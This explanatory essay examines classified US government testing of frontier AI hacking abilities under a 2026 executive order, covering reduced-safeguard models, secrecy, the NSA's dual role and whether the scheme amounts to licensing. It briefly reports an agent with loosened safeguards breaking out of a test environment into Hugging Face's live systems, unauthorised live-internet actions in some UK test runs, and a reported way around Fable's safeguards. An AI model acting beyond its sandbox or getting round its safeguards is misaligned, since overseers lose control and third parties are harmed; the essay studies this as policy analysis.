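# Classified government testing of frontier AI under public commitments to peaceful use

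## What is tested, what is secret and what "peaceful" means

Governments test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, to find out whether they could help someone break into computer networks or build a weapon. In the United States, part of this testing is secret by law. Its publicly stated purpose is to harden government and private computer systems against external threats, which President Trump set out in Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). In the same order he told several agencies to build a classified benchmark, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can hack, and left the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to set the threshold of concern. The NSA spies on foreign communications and also protects US systems. The public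 knows what the tests are for, but not what the testers ask, what the tests show the models can do, or who else in the government uses the results.

That last gap matters more because the testers have other interests in the models. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, wants access to all of them, as DiMolfetta reported in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026), and intelligence agencies already use AI in their daily work, according to Defense One (2026). Cyber Command, the part of the US military that fights in computer networks, is bringing AI into both offensive and defensive operations, as Axios described in *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, reads the order as directing agencies to assess how advanced models might serve both kinds of cyber operation. Assessing offensive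 uses could have an innocent purpose, since a defender has to know what an attacker could do. No public evidence settles whether a result from a safety test has ever reached a team planning an attack.

### Capability evaluations and reduced-safeguard models

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, as distinct from what it will agree to do. In a common kind of hacking task, the evaluators set up a server on a closed network, leave a flaw in it and hide a short string of text behind the flaw. They give the model a command line and a limited number of attempts. If the model reports the hidden text, it has found and exploited the flaw, and the evaluators count a success. They repeat this over many tasks of rising difficulty and compare the total with a threshold. It is not public whether the classified benchmark resembles this.

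Commercial models complicate the procedure because their makers train them to refuse dangerous requests and often add filters. If asked to break into the server, such a model may refuse. The tester then learns that the safeguard worked on that occasion, but not whether the model could have broken in. Testers therefore ask for a reduced-safeguard model, a version from which the developer has removed some or all of the refusals and filters. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, define the extreme case, a "pre-mitigation model", as one that refuses no user query. Such a version does not always exist already, because developers may train a model to be useful and to refuse in the same process. They then have to build a "helpful-only" version for the test.

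They argue that this is worth the trouble because safeguards can be bypassed or removed. Users find prompts that get round them ("jailbreaks"), customers undo them by training the model further through a company's own fine-tuning service, and a thief who steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, may get a version that never had any. A model that refuses every dangerous request may be harmless, or it may be very dangerous and well guarded, and testers cannot tell which from the guarded version alone. In the second case, a company might reasonably offer the model through a monitored online service, but it should not publish the weights. Even testing the unguarded version gives only a lower bound on what the model can do, because better prompting or better tools might have revealed more.

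Bowen and colleagues found in 2025 that government and independent evaluators mostly worked with the safeguarded versions. That has changed in the United States, where the government's civilian testing centre is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST. In May 2026 NIST announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that support testing in classified environments. Developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to the announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent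 Goes Off-Script*.

Testers need a model that will attempt any hacking task without objection, which is also what an attacker would most like to have. The handover is therefore dual use, fit for protection and for attack, whatever the people receiving the model intend. The executive order provides for requirements on "use" and nondisclosure when developers give the government access, but their terms are not public. They could rule out operational use of the model altogether or barely cover it.

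### Classification and the reasons for it

Classification is a legal status for information. In the United States, an authorised official marks a document Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, according to how much damage its release could do to national security. Giving it to an unauthorised person can then be a crime. A reader needs both a clearance, which the government grants after investigating the person's background, and a "need to know", which means that their job requires them to see this particular material. A Top Secret clearance therefore does not give access to every Top Secret file. An official who helps to write a test may have no need to know how another office uses the scores, and a professor who could readily judge the test's quality may have no clearance.

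A government can also keep a document from the public without classifying it, by declining to publish it. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the separate framework under which developers bring their models to the government. The White House does not plan to release the framework either, according to three people familiar with the discussions cited in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026). Participating companies can see it, but allied governments and researchers outside the process cannot. It was still unpublished on 13 October 2026, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asked which models it covers and who has access to it. A reason for classifying test questions does not necessarily justify withholding a document like this, so it helps to ask how much each reason covers.

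Nuclear weapons provide the clearest reason for secrecy. Testing whether a model can correct a faulty bomb design requires an answer key, which is itself weapons knowledge. Under the Atomic Energy Act, such knowledge is secret from the moment it exists, without any official having to classify it, which is why lawyers call it "born secret". Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, treat the Act as a precedent for classifying dangerous AI research, though they expect a serious free-speech challenge if the government tried to stop private researchers from publishing. The government doesn't face that problem when it keeps its own tests secret. No comparable law makes hacking knowledge secret automatically, and security researchers routinely publish software flaws. The cyber benchmark is secret because the president and his officials chose to keep it secret, and they could decide to release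 parts of it.

Another reason for secrecy, unrelated to national security, is that published test questions and their solutions are likely to end up in the training data of later models, because developers train on enormous quantities of text from the internet. If evaluators post a task about a flaw in a file-transfer program, next year's model may solve it from memory, and nobody could tell whether its higher score reflected greater ability. This is a good reason to keep questions private while they are in use, but not to hide results. Even a university can keep questions in a locked folder and release them once it stops using them.

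Adversaries could also use a known threshold as a target. If officials announced that a model becomes worrying once it can break into a certain class of system unaided, a foreign laboratory would learn which ability the Americans regard as decisive, and perhaps where they think their defences are weak. A developer who wanted to avoid attention could train a model to score just below the threshold. The history of the atomic bomb shows how much withholding a single result can matter. As Mark and Scher recount, physicists in the United States held back a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of.

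The parallel is weaker than it looks, because the graphite figure was a fact about nature that the other side had missed, whereas a threshold is a line that officials draw. A foreign laboratory can test its own models without knowing where that line is. Secrecy also disadvantages friendly developers, who "may or may not" learn how the NSA has assessed their model, according to Breaking Defense (2026). In the same article, Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, complained of a benchmark "you can't see or contest". A company that does not know the standard cannot easily show that the government has misapplied it.

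### Two readings of "peaceful"

When a government promises that a technology will serve peaceful purposes, "peaceful" may mean non-military or only non-aggressive. The stricter meaning rules out any use by armed forces, even in self-defense, while the looser one allows military use that involves no unlawful attack. The United States took the looser reading in space, where it flew spy satellites under a policy of peaceful use.

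The difference shows up quickly with an AI test. Imagine that a model under evaluation finds an unknown flaw in a widely used router.

- CAISI tells the manufacturer, which repairs it. This is peaceful on either reading.
- The NSA uses the finding to protect an army network. That is military, and it is not aggressive.
- The NSA keeps the flaw to itself and reads a foreign ministry's mail through it. Nobody has used armed force, and a lawyer could well deny that this is aggression, but many people who heard the word "peaceful" would feel misled.
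- Cyber Command uses the flaw to shut down a power station in a country that has attacked no one. This fails both readings.

All four begin with the same test and the same result, so an observer cannot tell, even from close study of the test, which of them will happen.

The strict reading also raises a problem about who does the testing. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, so a benchmark under the NSA director's control is military before any testing begins. Moving the work to a civilian body helps only somewhat, because the US Department of Commerce has given CAISI the job of coordinating with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to develop evaluation methods and carry out evaluations. Either the strict reading rules out most of the testing the United States now does, or it has to apply to how the results are used, regardless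 of who does the testing.

The word "peaceful" does not appear in Executive Order 14409. The order's stated policy includes hardening systems against threats and cultivating "America's advanced AI-enabled capabilities", a phrase broad enough to include weapons. Any promise that military use of the test results would break must therefore come from another source.

### Promises about purpose, method and openness

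Public commitments about AI can also differ in whether they concern purpose, method or openness. A promise about purpose states what the technology or the test is for. A promise about method rules out certain conduct even when the purpose is good. A promise about openness states what the government will report, and to whom. The executive order contains elements of all three. Its purpose is the protective one already described. On method, nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence for releasing a model. On openness, agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so an agency could comply while sharing almost nothing.

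A promise to publish is much easier for outsiders to check than a promise to use test results only for a stated purpose. Outsiders can see whether a report appears, but they can't see what officials do with the results in private months later.

CAISI's own reports make a fair example. The centre reviewed models for security risks and had been publishing reports of its reviews. In June 2026, according to unnamed sources of the *Wall Street Journal*, whose story Gizmodo relayed in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, administration officials told it to pause those reports while agencies carried out the new executive order. Senator Budd wrote to two White House officials about the matter on 26 June, in the *CAISI Letter* (2026) from his office. Suppose the story is right, and suppose that CAISI's staff went on testing as before and passed every flaw they found to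 the developer. The protective purpose would be fully intact. Companies would repair their models, and hospitals and banks would be safer for it. The public would meanwhile have lost its only official account of what the models can do. If the government had promised to publish, it would have broken that promise without doing anything aggressive or even military. (Whether it had promised, or CAISI had merely been in the habit of publishing, is a fair question. A habit is easier to drop.)

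The Commerce Department also took down its web page on the May agreements, according to a Reuters report that The Next Web covered in *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*. The removal makes it harder to hold the department to what it announced, though it does not change what the testers do with the models.

Disclosure can also be partial. On 2 December 2026 the NSA and two other US bodies stated jointly that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. They did not name the affected systems, as The Paypers noted in *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, but they concluded that there was no immediate and widespread threat. The discoveries came from the companies and not from a government test, but an agency could report a classified test in the same way, giving its conclusion but withholding the evidence.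 Readers of such a statement know that a secret exists and roughly what it concerns, but they have to take the conclusion on trust. That was not easy here, because the NSA also spoke of a "significant threat" to encryption, as Daily Sabah reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The two remarks are compatible, since a threat can be significant without being immediate, but readers who don't know which systems are weak cannot tell how worried to be.

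A government can also break a promise about its methods while its purpose remains protective. For example, it might promise to delete its copy of a reduced-safeguard model after thirty days, then secretly keep it to look for more flaws in hospital software.

### Testing a model and monitoring its users

Secret testing is easy to confuse with secret monitoring. In a test, officials write the questions and study the model's answers, and no member of the public need be involved. Testing usually happens before release, but giving prepared tasks to a model already on sale is also testing, and CAISI's agreements cover both. Monitoring means reading or automatically scanning what people ask a model and what it does for them. Developers do this to catch customers who break their rules. If an intelligence agency did it in secret, it would be surveillance, and the relevant law and promises would be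 those that protect private communications.

Testing a model and monitoring its users can serve the same purpose. To find out whether a released model helps criminals write malicious software, a tester would ask it to write some, while a monitor would look for customers who had asked. The government might well learn more about real misuse from monitoring, but it would do so by going through the conversations of a great many people who had done nothing wrong.

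Executive Order 14409 deals with access to models and gives the government no access to users' conversations. Whether an agency obtains any under surveillance law is a separate question. Testing and surveillance could still overlap, because real conversations would make realistic test questions. An agency that built a benchmark from them would be testing a model with material that it or the developer had collected by monitoring people.

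## How the United States tests frontier models in secret

President Trump ordered a classified benchmark almost two years after the US government first made agreements to test commercial models. His order left those agreements in place, so a developer may now deal with both a civilian testing centre and an intelligence agency over the same model.

### How the testing grew

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. The institute was to receive each company's major new models before and after their release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements did not provide for public reporting of the tests and left out the other frontier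 developers. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 closed much of the gap in coverage. When NIST announced them, it did not announce any duty to publish, and CAISI reportedly stopped publishing reports in June.

In May, NIST reported more than 40 evaluations, but it is unclear how many models the government tested before their release. NIST used the phrase "such evaluations" just after describing agreements that cover testing both before and after release, so it could mean either. PYMNTS took all of them to be pre-release tests.

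CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of experts from several agencies. Evaluators from across the government may take part in CAISI's tests, and they regularly give feedback through the taskforce. A developer that gives a model to a civilian standards institute may therefore also be showing it to other parts of the government. NIST's May announcement does not specify which agencies' staff have worked with reduced-safeguard models, or how they may use what they learned.

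Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, made this specialist work a concern for the president. It could find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software, faster than defenders could repair them. Anthropic therefore held the model back in April 2026 and shared a preview with 150 organisations and experts in cyber defence, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). By the end of that month, CAISI and the NSA, a spy agency that also works on cyber defence, had the preview too, Axios reported. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which works solely on defence and protects civilian government networks, did not have it.

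The White House then drafted an order that asked developers for 90 days of early access. Trump rejected it in May, hours before he was due to sign it. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that. The version he signed on 2 June asks for up to 30 days.

### One model's path through the order

Suppose a company is weeks from releasing a model that has done alarmingly well on the company's own hacking tests. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 sets out what may happen next.

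Trump told three departments to develop "a classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models", according to the Federal Register text. They are the Treasury, the Defense Department (acting through the director of the NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through the director of CISA). They must consult the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, among others. Commerce, which has the longest record of testing these models under agreement, therefore has only an advisory role in the official benchmark.

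The company can now "engage the Federal Government to determine" whether its model counts as a covered frontier model, but it does not have to. Section 3 does not mention models with reduced safeguards, and it is not public whether the classified benchmark uses them, though it probably does.

Running a model without safeguards also carries risks. In July 2026 OpenAI loosened a model's safeguards to measure how well it could exploit software flaws in a supposedly isolated environment. The resulting agent broke into part of the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. Trump's order calls for cybersecurity and insider-risk rules when the government holds a company's model.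 The Congressional Research Service adds that federal systems full of model details and threat data would attract attackers.

The testers compare the model with the threshold. The departments are to "determine the threshold" for designation, and the next sentence reads "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA". The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, as appropriate, others in the Defense Department, but need not follow their advice. Read strictly, the "determination" is the choice of threshold. DiMolfetta and Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* both take the director to decide on individual models as well. This broader reading would give the director far more power. The director could designate one company's model and pass over a rival's with the same score, and nobody outside would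 notice while the threshold and the scores stay secret.

Christopher Koopman, who complained that nobody can contest the benchmark, thinks a company cannot refuse the designation: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." He is right about a model already on sale, because the NSA can buy access to it like any other customer. But the agency cannot run its benchmark on an unreleased model until someone hands the model over. In either case, section 3 attaches no duty to the label.

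If the model qualifies, the company may give the government access for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". This period comes before release to trusted partners, although press reports often describe it as 30 days before public release. Just Security points out that the government gets access first and the trusted partners next, with no date or terms for anyone else. The order does not define a trusted partner, limit how long the partners' privileged access may last, or specify whether the government must give up its own access after the 30 days. A company and the government could agree to restrict a model to themselves and the trusted partners indefinitely.

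The company and the government choose the partners together, and one stated aim is to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Elsewhere in the order, Trump told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The protective purpose is most convincing here, because a small bank that gets the model a few weeks early can look for security flaws in its own systems before a thief with the same model does.

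The licensing clause at the end of section 3 says that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing a model. There is no pass mark that a model must reach before it goes on sale. But the clause limits only what section 3 authorises. Section 5 leaves intact all the powers agencies hold under other laws, and says that the order creates no right that a company could enforce against the government in court. These phrases are standard in executive orders, but they mattered ten days later.

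### The NSA's two missions

The NSA intercepts foreign communications and breaks into the networks that carry them. It also protects American systems, mainly those that hold military and intelligence secrets. These two jobs conflict over unknown software flaws, because the agency's defenders want a flaw fixed, but its interceptors can use the flaw only until that happens.

The NSA's director is also chief of the Central Security Service (which links the agency to the armed forces' codebreakers), commander of Cyber Command, and National Manager for the government's most sensitive systems. Joshua Rudd listed these roles while seeking confirmation, in written answers published by the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026), and promised a "strategic balance" between them. The official who decides when a model has become dangerously good at hacking therefore also commands the military force that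 hacks, and some critics object to this arrangement.

The agency's recent work on AI reflects both missions. In December 2026, after the companies' cryptography disclosures, the NSA acted publicly in its defensive role. It advised the agencies that work with national security systems to move to "post-quantum" encryption, which is designed to resist both quantum and ordinary computers, and to isolate and monitor whatever they could not fix at once. In the same release, the NSA warned that adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* adds that intelligence agencies "in the U.S. and elsewhere" do this.

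The agency's use of Mythos reflects its intelligence mission. DiMolfetta relays a *New York Times* report in which current and former officials said the NSA was trying out the model on the defences of US military networks and assessing how well it could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. This is the best public evidence that one agency applies the same frontier model to both missions. It does not show that anything passed from a safety test to an intelligence operation. The NSA was using Mythos under special arrangements with Anthropic, and nothing in the report connects that work with the classified benchmark.

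In August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to all the models and added that "we're going to take advantage of that". DiMolfetta notes that "access" could mean several things. The agency might query a model through the company's own service, run a copy inside a government system, or receive a model for security testing. Kosiba did not distinguish between analysts who query a released model, as customers do, and testers who have an unguarded copy of an unreleased one, which no customer can buy. Nor did he name the companies involved or say whether any had given the NSA an unreleased system. In NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of 5 June, Trump told the security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. Kosiba did promise that people would check the agency's use of AI against surveillance law and its internal rules. Those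 checks may well be strict, but they concern whether a use is lawful, so they could still allow offensive uses.

### The August framework

Trump gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary framework, which should turn section 3 into working rules. A White House official told Axios that they finished on time (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* cites a Politico report that the three companies asked to continue A/B testing during development and that the White House agreed. In an A/B test, a developer gives different versions of a product to different groups and compares the results. The companies presumably feared that every variant would count as a new model and need its own 30-day review.

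On 4 August the White House briefed a larger group, including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and several smaller firms, as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that even the companies that had commented on the draft had not seen the final details before that day. Semafor also expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way. Forlini's sources spoke of a "current draft", so the document may have been less finished than the official claimed.

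The White House told the companies that the programme would not include open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download and modify. On the same day Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told a security conference that he wanted American open-source AI to become the preferred choice of "planet Earth". The exclusion is hard to defend on security grounds, because early access would be more useful for an open-weight model than for a closed one. A company can switch off a model that it runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. However, the NSA can test an open-weight model without permission once it is released, and it may do so outside the framework.

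The White House official defended keeping an unclassified document from the public, saying that its being unclassified did not mean the administration would "broadcast" it to everyone. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) complained that a hidden evaluation cannot help anyone learn whether a fault lay in the model or in how someone had set it up. On 3 August, five Democratic senators wrote to the administration to ask which agencies would decide, whether independent experts would take part and how a developer could appeal. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. The advocacy group Protect Democracy has since sued over the framework, as Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be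 using AI framework*.

The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News covered it in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. No release or leak was publicly known by 4 December 2026.

| | What is publicly known |
|---|---|
| Text | None of it, only the topics that the order requires it to cover |
| Models | Closed models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, according to Campus Technology; the threshold is secret |
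| Participants | Some of the companies at the August briefing, but not which of them joined |
| Trusted partners | Neither names nor criteria |
| Foreign governments | Conner lists as an open question whether the framework bars companies from sharing models with them |
| Operation | In August DiMolfetta found no confirmation that any company had begun to supply models through it |

The gap about foreign governments could soon have practical effects. Britain's AI Security Institute helped to test the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model before its launch in June. If the framework forbids such sharing, the United States will lose an independent check on its own results, and Britain will no longer be able to examine models before its citizens use them. When Axios asked about access under the framework, the European Union declined to comment and the United Kingdom did not reply.

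It is easy to confuse the framework with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September. The accord is a published page of voluntary commitments about the companies' own safety controls, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains. At a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a first review by a board committee by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Neither account mentions any role for the auditors in the classified benchmark. (On the day of the signing Trump also ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", which presumably explains CAISI's new name.)

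### The case for a voluntary and fast scheme

The administration defends the scheme chiefly by pointing to speed. David Sacks, the White House adviser who reportedly led the opposition to the 90-day draft, said the shorter period lets laboratories take part "without delaying new model releases". His claim is plausible if a company needs a month to prepare a launch anyway. Cairncross has argued that regulation would "strangle growth" and that its rules would be obsolete within 48 hours of being written. He wants a "flexible, adaptable structure" in which government and companies exchange information and respond quickly to problems. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) describes the order as an "early look" that makes officials more aware of security risks without requiring a licence.

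This argument has some merit. Developers have regularly released models with hacking abilities similar to those of Mythos since April, so a statute that named a particular test score would soon be out of date. Testers also need the developer to supply the version without safeguards and explain how to get the most out of it, and a company forced to help might do only the minimum.

Still, Cairncross's argument applies best to the technical content of the rules. Rules on who decides, whether they must give reasons and where a developer can appeal would not go out of date in 48 hours. Congress could set these by law and still let the testers change the test every week. The Congressional Research Service also identifies drawbacks of voluntary testing: a major developer may decline to take part, the criteria may cover too few models, and 30 days may not be long enough to find what matters. The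 Service raises the possibility of federal testing requirements but does not recommend them.

### Whether the scheme is a licence in practice

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to obtain an export licence before any foreign national could use its Fable and Mythos models, inside or outside the United States. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

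The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that somebody had shown officials a way around Fable's safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company reviewed a report of the technique and concluded that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Anthropic is an interested party, and the directive contained nothing that could be used to check its account. Before the launch, Anthropic had worked with the US government, among others, to test Fable's safeguards. The government restricted the model anyway, which counts against the idea that cooperation protects a developer.

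The classified benchmark seems to have played no part in the directive. Its deadline was still seven weeks away, and press reports trace the directive to a warning that another US company gave senior officials, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that the measure had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported. The controls also cut off parts of the NSA from Mythos 5.

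On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, and four days later he lifted the controls on both models. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed in return to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick reserved the power to reimpose the controls.

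OpenAI also announced a limited release on 26 June. It had planned to release GPT-5.6 widely, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners, whose identities it shared with the government. Sam Altman, its chief executive, introduced the announcement with the words "Bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, which followed the next day.

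The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes from these events that the framework is voluntary in name only. It concedes that no single step amounts to a licensing regime but argues that together they do, because every developer now knows what happened to Anthropic. The complaint also comes from outside the president's opponents on the left. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) repeats its author's claim, made when Trump signed the order, that the order was really setting up a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime", and treats the June restrictions as proof.

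A licensing system normally requires everyone in some class to get permission before acting, and the law penalises anyone who acts without it. The directive to Anthropic had legal force, since export law carries civil and criminal penalties, but it applied to one company, came after release, and on its face restricted access by foreigners. In the OpenAI case, the government delayed a release, but through a request that, as far as is publicly known, had no legal force. Whether OpenAI needed permission in practice depends on whether it could safely have refused, which would have taken some courage two weeks after Fable became unavailable. Google said on 21 July that it had made its 3.5 Flash Cyber model available to the government before release, and Forlini mentions no resulting delay or restriction.

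The legal threat may also be weaker than it looked in June. Mayer Brown's lawyers found that Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The department had also advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology, is not an export. A pending bill would give it power over remote access, which suggests that it lacks that power now. One provision in the letter concerns military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but the licence requirement covered every foreigner. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. Because the controls are gone, the court may never decide the case, and the threat's effect would then depend on how strong the companies think it is.

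Just Security doubts that the government is simply imposing its will on the industry. The order calls for the framework's rules to be designed "with AI developers" and mentions no other outside group, so the largest companies can help decide who counts as a trusted partner and gets the best models early. On this view, they have less to fear from the scheme than their smaller competitors. The concession on A/B testing fits this view better than the events of June, when one of the largest companies lost its main products for more than two weeks and another delayed a launch.

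The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights argues in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the clause denying any licensing requirement shuts out an "FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. But the Center also looks further ahead to a compulsory scheme, which would need a government benchmark that shows when a model has crossed a dangerous line. With that benchmark already in place, a later Congress could make release depend on the result.

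The government can interrupt the release of a frontier model, and it has done so once by directive and once by request. The evidence so far does not support the critics' broader claim, because it does not show that every covered model needs approval. The unpublished text of the framework might settle the point either way. Calling this power a licence is too generous in one respect, because licence applicants can usually read the criteria, learn the reasons for a refusal and appeal, whereas Anthropic got a letter without details. Anthropic does not object to the power itself, and wants the government to be able to block unsafe models under a statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress likewise asks Congress for a temporary power to restrict models, subject to review by the courts.

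Commerce did not breach the wording of the licensing clause, because it acted under export law rather than section 3. But a developer might have read the clause as an assurance that Washington would not decide when its models could go on sale, and that reading would have proved wrong within two weeks.

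## What governments have promised about the use of AI

As far as the public record shows, no state has promised to use AI only for peaceful purposes. Governments have agreed to less, for example that civilian AI should be safe, or that armed forces must obey international law when they use AI. They have also excluded defence and national security from most of the rules that would bind them. Some of the firmest limits on what a government may do with a frontier model have come from the companies that make the models, and in 2026 one of those companies was in court against the Pentagon.

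### International texts and their exceptions

Governments issued the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI safety summit, in Britain in November 2023. The same year, the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy and invited other states to endorse it. The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on civilian AI in March 2024 (78/265) and another on military AI that December (79/239). Also in 2024, the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a convention on AI for signature, and the EU adopted its AI Act.

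| Text | Operative words | Whom it binds | Defence and national security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | AI should be "safe, in such a way as to be human-centric, trustworthy and responsible" | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU; politically only | No mention of military use |
| Resolution 78/265 | States should refrain from using AI that cannot comply with human rights law | UN members, politically only | Covers only systems "in the non-military domain" |
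| Resolution 79/239 | International law applies to military AI "throughout all stages of the life cycle" | UN members, politically only | Takes military use for granted |
| Political Declaration | Military use "can and should be ethical, responsible, and enhance international security" | Endorsing states, politically only | Takes military use for granted |
| Council of Europe convention | AI activities should be "fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law" | States that ratify it, in law | Leaves out national defence; lets states leave out national security |
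| EU AI Act | Bans some uses of AI and regulates others | Companies and public bodies in the EU market, in law | Article 2(3) leaves out systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" |

The negotiators addressed civilian and military AI in separate texts so that no government had to promise peaceful use. They left military uses out of resolution 78/265, which covers civilian AI, and they wrote the texts on military AI assuming that armies would use the technology. Intelligence agencies can fall on either side of this division. The NSA is a military agency but the CIA is not, so a CIA analyst who uses a frontier model to read a foreign minister's mail is arguably working in the non-military domain. The call to respect human rights in resolution 78/265 would then apply to the analyst's work, though the resolution is not binding.

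The Bletchley Declaration is the text most relevant to secret testing. It calls for better tools for safety testing and more transparency from "private actors developing frontier AI capabilities", but it contains no specific promise by the signatories to publish the results of their own tests.

The Council of Europe convention lets a state exclude its national security work, on the understanding that this work still respects international law, including human rights law. The convention also doesn't cover research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights. A hacking test on a closed network would hardly do that, but a test that officials built from people's private conversations might. Even then, a government could invoke the national security exception.

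Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells the same model to the public and to a defence ministry, the Act still covers the civilian use. But the same paragraph leaves national security to the member states, whatever kind of body does the work for them. A French or German intelligence service could therefore test a model in secret, or hire a contractor to do it, without having to report the test under the Act.

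States that endorse the Political Declaration promise to test their military AI rigorously. Such tests are meant to let soldiers rely on the systems, so a secret evaluation could help a government keep this promise.

### China's positions and the dialogue with the United States

China has talked about peace and restraint more than the United States has, but it hasn't renounced military AI either. In a December 2021 position paper, it asked states, especially major ones, to "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage". In the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it called for a "prudent and responsible" attitude to military AI. Both requests imply that armies will have it. China also sponsored a 2021 General Assembly resolution on "peaceful uses", which concerned the right of states to obtain technology for peaceful purposes and reads more like a complaint about export controls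 than an offer of restraint.

The clearest limit the United States and China share is on nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. This rules out letting AI make that decision but does not restrict any other military use of AI.

Axios reported that after Trump met Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Beijing called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Such contact could be valuable if an AI agent from one country broke into a hospital's computers in the other. But an incident channel does not restrict what either government's agencies may do on purpose, and an official using it still has to decide how much to admit about a secret programme.

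### The White House accord

Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September "almost like a constitution" and "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The accord is not legally enforceable. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, along with OpenAI's president. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, although his company has an agreement with CAISI for government testing.

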